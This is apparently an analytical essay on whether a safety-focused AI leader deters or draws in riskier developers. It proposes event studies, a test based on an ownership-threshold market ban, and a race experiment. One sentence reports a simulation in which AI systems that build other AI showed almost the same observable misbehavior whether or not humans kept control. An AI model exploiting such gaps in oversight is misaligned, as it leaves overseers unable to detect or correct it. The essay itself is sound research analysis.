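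How far open-weight models lag behind closed ones also depends on the skill measured. Open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months this year on Epoch's general index, but Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put the best open-weight models six to seven months behind on cybersecurity.

Epoch's scores also change after publication. GPT-6 Astra's score was 166 when Lee wrote about it and 169 by November (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The four-month gap for open-weight models was 8 points, so 3 points correspond to about six weeks. Researchers should settle on a definition before they look at the count, because otherwise they could choose one that shows the trend they expected.

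### Safety spending and testing time

Anthropic has published one estimate of its safety effort, which put safety work at about 6% of its research and development computing in the week of July 13–20, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). The figure is probably a little low, because Anthropic counted work that helped safety and capabilities equally as capabilities work. Globaia, which publishes charts of AI progress, notes that Anthropic dropped a planned outside check of how it divides its computing between safety and capabilities.

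Other companies haven't published comparable figures, so people have tried other measures. The Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson counted about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%, according to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* estimates the safety share of each lab's published research by using a language model to sort the titles. But it compares DeepMind's index of papers with posts on the other companies' websites, and a company can spend heavily on safety without publishing much.

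The best available trend data come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind scored 2.66, 2.28 and 2.01, all slightly lower than in December 2025. Meta's score rose to 1.32, but xAI's fell by almost half, to 0.65, and DeepSeek's by more than half, to 0.47. OpenAI had stopped catching up with Anthropic, and xAI and DeepSeek, two of the weakest developers, had fallen further behind.

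The index also found that Meta had joined the three leaders in weakening or dropping promises to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement. The retreat counts against a race to the top, but it doesn't help choose between the other two views, since we would expect it under both. The institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3, before the delayed training runs and embedded evaluators.

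Testing time is harder to measure because outsiders can see when a company releases a model but not when it finished training it. The company may also use the model internally for months before releasing it. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said that outside safety tests came after it had deployed its model broadly inside the company, while xAI said they came before. xAI gets much worse safety grades, so a good answer on timing doesn't guarantee good tests. To see whether a rival is hurrying, researchers would need to know when it finished training the model, began using it internally and released it.

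### What decides nothing

An observation helps tell the views apart only if it is more likely under one than the other. Suppose a quick release by a rival is 80% likely if a safe leader deters more dangerous developers and 90% likely if it invites them. Seeing a quick release multiplies the odds of the invitation view by 0.9/0.8, or about 1.1, so we learn almost nothing. If a fall in entrants' funding is 60% likely under the deterrence view and 20% likely under the invitation view, seeing it triples the odds of the deterrence view.

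All three views predict the following, so none of these observations should change anyone's mind:

- **More developers reach any fixed level of ability.** This happens because costs are falling.
- **A rival soon takes the record back.** Globaia counts 12 changes of record-holder since GPT-4 came out, or one roughly every 2.7 months after GPT-4's long run in front. If the changes came at random times, the record would change hands within three months of any given date about two-thirds of the time.
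- **The leader calls for a slowdown while speeding up.** Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, point out that Amodei made his September appeal while METR was still measuring how much Anthropic had sped up. A leader might do this to protect a useful lead, because it is caught in a race it helped start, or because nobody can afford to slow down alone.
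- **Companies support a pause on conditions.** According to the Future of Life Institute, every such call would take effect only if several companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped together on terms that others could verify. None of the companies promised to go first.

Forecasters of AI risk often can't tell from what they observe whether things will end well or badly. EleutherAI, a research group, simulated whether people would keep control of AI systems that build other AI systems. For every path that ended well, another ended badly with almost the same observable misbehavior.

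### Why a correlation settles little

Falling costs could increase the number of frontier developers even if Anthropic's lead deterred some organizations. If the number grew as Anthropic moved ahead, critics might say that Anthropic had drawn developers in when it had actually discouraged them. Suppose three organizations can afford to build a certain kind of model this year, and 20 can afford it next year because the price has dropped. If the leader deters half of the 20, ten still go ahead, and the number of developers more than triples.

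A company gets ahead when money, chips and talented researchers are plentiful, and those conditions also help newcomers. A dominant leader and many newcomers can therefore appear together even if neither caused the other. Outside events can also lead several companies to show restraint at once. OpenAI and Anthropic delayed training runs in a year when models were breaking into real systems. If Google now delays one as well, it may be reacting to the same events rather than to its competitors.

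The third difficulty is that we can't rerun history to see what would have happened if Anthropic's founders had stayed at OpenAI in 2021. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have each led at some point, but they differed in much more than how careful they were, and AI changed between their periods in the lead.

### Borrowing the event study

Economists partly address these problems with event studies. They look at what changed shortly before and after a sudden event, and compare that with what happened to a similar group the event didn't affect. They do this for as many events as they can find, so that one coincidence doesn't decide the result. Goolsbee and Syverson used this approach in their work on Southwest Airlines.

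Studies of Google's Android app store offer a closer comparison to AI, because app developers there can suddenly face competition from the platform's owner. They suggest that an incumbent's move can discourage or encourage competitors, even on the same platform. Wen Wen and Feng Zhu (2019) found that when Google looked likely to enter a market, threatened developers updated their existing apps less and moved some of their effort to other apps. But Jens Foerderer and colleagues (2018) found that after Google launched its own photo app, makers of other photo apps innovated more, apparently because Google had attracted attention to photo apps in general.

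Invented numbers can illustrate the comparison for AI. In the six months before a leader's advance, new frontier developers raise $10 billion and robotics start-ups raise $20 billion. In the next six months, robotics start-ups raise $30 billion, which is 50% more. If general enthusiasm for AI raises funding for both groups by the same proportion, frontier developers should raise $15 billion. Raising more than that, such as $22 billion, would suggest that the advance attracted investors to them, while raising less, such as $11 billion, would suggest that it discouraged investors.

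Robotics may be a poor comparison group if the leader's models also make robots more useful. Researchers should repeat the calculation with other comparison groups and for dates when nothing happened, to see how often an effect that large appears by chance.

### Test 1: surprise advances and surprise restraint

The first test would compare new developers' entry and rivals' release dates before and after unexpected moves by the leader, since rivals and investors will already have reacted to moves they expected. Mythos Preview was a surprise advance in April, and Claude Fable 5.2 was another in November, when its record score was above Epoch's earlier trend. The restricted release of Mythos and Anthropic's latest training delay were moves toward restraint.

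Reactions take different lengths of time, so each outcome should be measured over its own period. Within a month of Fable 5.2's release, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had matched its score. OpenAI must have trained most of that model beforehand, so it could have changed only the release date in response. A company can change a release date in weeks and a hiring plan in months, but founding a new developer and training its first competitive model can take years.

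The government order that led Anthropic to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is useful as evidence because neither Anthropic nor its rivals chose its timing. The order came on June 12 (Chen 2026, *Anthropic is complying with a government order*), and the government lifted the restrictions on June 30 (Miller 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

Researchers could check whether customers moved to less careful developers during those 18 days, and whether rivals sped up their releases or eased their pace. But Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so few customers could have come to depend on it. The order also gave every American developer reason to think it might be next, and the government later put similar restrictions on an OpenAI model.

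Much of the data for this test already exists. Epoch's index has release dates. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* tracks funding, staff and computing, and keeps a daily archive of job postings at Anthropic and OpenAI. The postings could show whether either company hires more safety staff after the other makes a commitment. Embedded evaluators could record when companies finish training. Anthropic might object to publishing those dates, as it did with much of METR's evidence, but evaluators could instead report only how long testing took.

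Founders' and investors' reasons for entering or staying out would be most useful if researchers collected them before each event. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes a worry in August that cheap open-weight models would destroy the leading labs' profits. An investor who stays out because of that worry is afraid of the followers and shouldn't be counted as deterred by the leader.

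Forecasters could help estimate what rivals would have done without the event. If they regularly predict when each company will release its next major model, researchers can compare the real date with the predictions from just before the leader's surprise. Anthropic's delay offers a chance to start now, because its planned January start could slip. Useful questions would be:

- Will OpenAI or Google announce a delay of at least four weeks before April 2027?
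- Will OpenAI release a new flagship model before Anthropic starts training?

Forecasters could answer each question twice, once assuming Anthropic starts in January and once assuming it waits. A difference between the answers wouldn't prove that Anthropic's choice caused it, though, because another alarming incident could make all the companies wait.

The results could favor each view as follows:

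- **Keeps danger out:** new entrants raise less than expected after advances, and rivals slow down after restraint.
- **Draws danger in:** entrants raise more after advances, and rivals release early.
- **Shared limits:** neither changes much. A stronger test of this view would need a law that limits speed, which the White House Accord doesn't do.

The main confounder is other events at the same time, such as a hacking scare or a rival's release. The shortage of surprise advances to study is nearly as serious a problem. Suppose a rival releases a major model in about a third of all four-week periods. If a release followed six of 12 surprise advances within four weeks, that could easily be luck, since chance alone would produce six or more about 18% of the time. Luck would become an unlikely explanation only at eight or more, which would happen by chance about 2% of the time.

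### Test 2: markets the leader refuses

The second test would compare customers Anthropic won't serve with similar customers it will. If a safe leader keeps dangerous developers out by taking their customers, those developers should do better among the customers Anthropic refuses. If a safe leader mostly attracts dangerous developers by proving there is money to be made, they should do at least as well among the customers Anthropic will serve. On the third view, they should do about equally well with both groups, unless the law treats the groups differently.

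The simplest test compares markets where Anthropic's filters block some requests, such as biology, with markets where they rarely do, such as law. It needs figures on developers, sales, prices and precautions in each market. The main confounder is that the customers Anthropic refuses want fewer safeguards, and their demand would attract less careful developers even if Anthropic had never existed.

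Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model, over concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost the contract. Researchers could count how many developers sell to the military before and after that, but most of these suppliers would have been selling to it anyway. The Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic itself had all been dropping earlier bans on military work since 2024, while xAI and Mistral were also looking for defense business.

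Anthropic's policy on China allows a fairer comparison. In September 2025, it extended its ban to any company more than half owned by firms from China or other unsupported regions, wherever that company operates. A business in Singapore that is 55% owned by Chinese firms is banned, but one that is 45% owned by them isn't. The two may be alike in most other ways, so a sharp difference in which AI they buy would probably be due to the ban.

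Suppose companies just below the line spend 10% of their AI budgets with developers that have weak precautions, and companies just above it spend 35%. The ban would then send about a quarter of the AI budgets of companies just above the line to less careful developers. If those companies mostly buy from another careful developer, the ban costs Anthropic money but doesn't fund anyone dangerous.

Researchers would need ownership records and data on companies' AI spending, perhaps from payment firms. There may be few companies near the threshold, and some may have rearranged their ownership to stay below it. The comparison would also show only where customers spend their money. To learn about entry, researchers would have to find out whether anyone started or expanded a dangerous developer because of that spending.

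### Test 3: a race that players can decline

An experiment can assign leaders at random, which nobody can do in the real industry. A new version of Fernández Domingos and Han's race could add a leader, a choice about whether to enter, and a disaster that hurts everybody.

Each group would have three people, each starting with 20 units of money. A computer plays the leader. The players learn how far ahead the leader is and whether it takes precautions. Each player then privately decides whether to keep the 20 units or spend them to enter a race for a prize of 100. Players who enter choose between safe moves and faster, unsafe ones, as in the earlier experiment. Unsafe moves raise the chance of a disaster in which everyone loses everything, including those who stayed out.

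If a player's entry would raise the chance of disaster from 10% to 20%, keeping the money is worth 20 × 0.9, or 18 units on average. Entering is worth 80 units times the player's chance of winning if there is no disaster. A player who cares only about money should therefore enter if that chance is above 22.5%.

The safe and unsafe leaders must be equally fast. Otherwise, more people might enter against the safe leader simply because it is easier to beat. Researchers could then vary speed separately and add two more conditions, one with no leader and one with a cap on unsafe moves for everybody. They would record who enters, how often each entrant plays unsafe, and how often disaster strikes:

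- **Keeps danger out:** fewer people enter against the safe leader than against the unsafe one or none at all, or those who enter play more safely.
- **Draws danger in:** more people enter against the safe leader, or they play less safely.
- **Shared limits:** the type of leader makes little difference, but the cap greatly reduces disasters.

An experiment would need about 170 people in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in entry from 50% to 35%. Five conditions would require about 850 people, compared with 338 in the earlier experiment. The researchers should also register their predictions in advance.

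The main confounder is that players may respond to the word "safe", or to what they think the researchers want, rather than to the leader's behavior. Neutral names for the moves would help. People playing for a few pounds also aren't much like Elon Musk or a defence ministry, so we can't use the experiment to estimate how many real developers would enter.

A game in which players know the size of the prize from the start would also fail to test one of the critics' main arguments, that a real leader shows others the technology works. In another version, players could be told that there is a 50% chance of no prize. Some would decide whether to enter before the leader finds out if there is one, and others after seeing the leader succeed.
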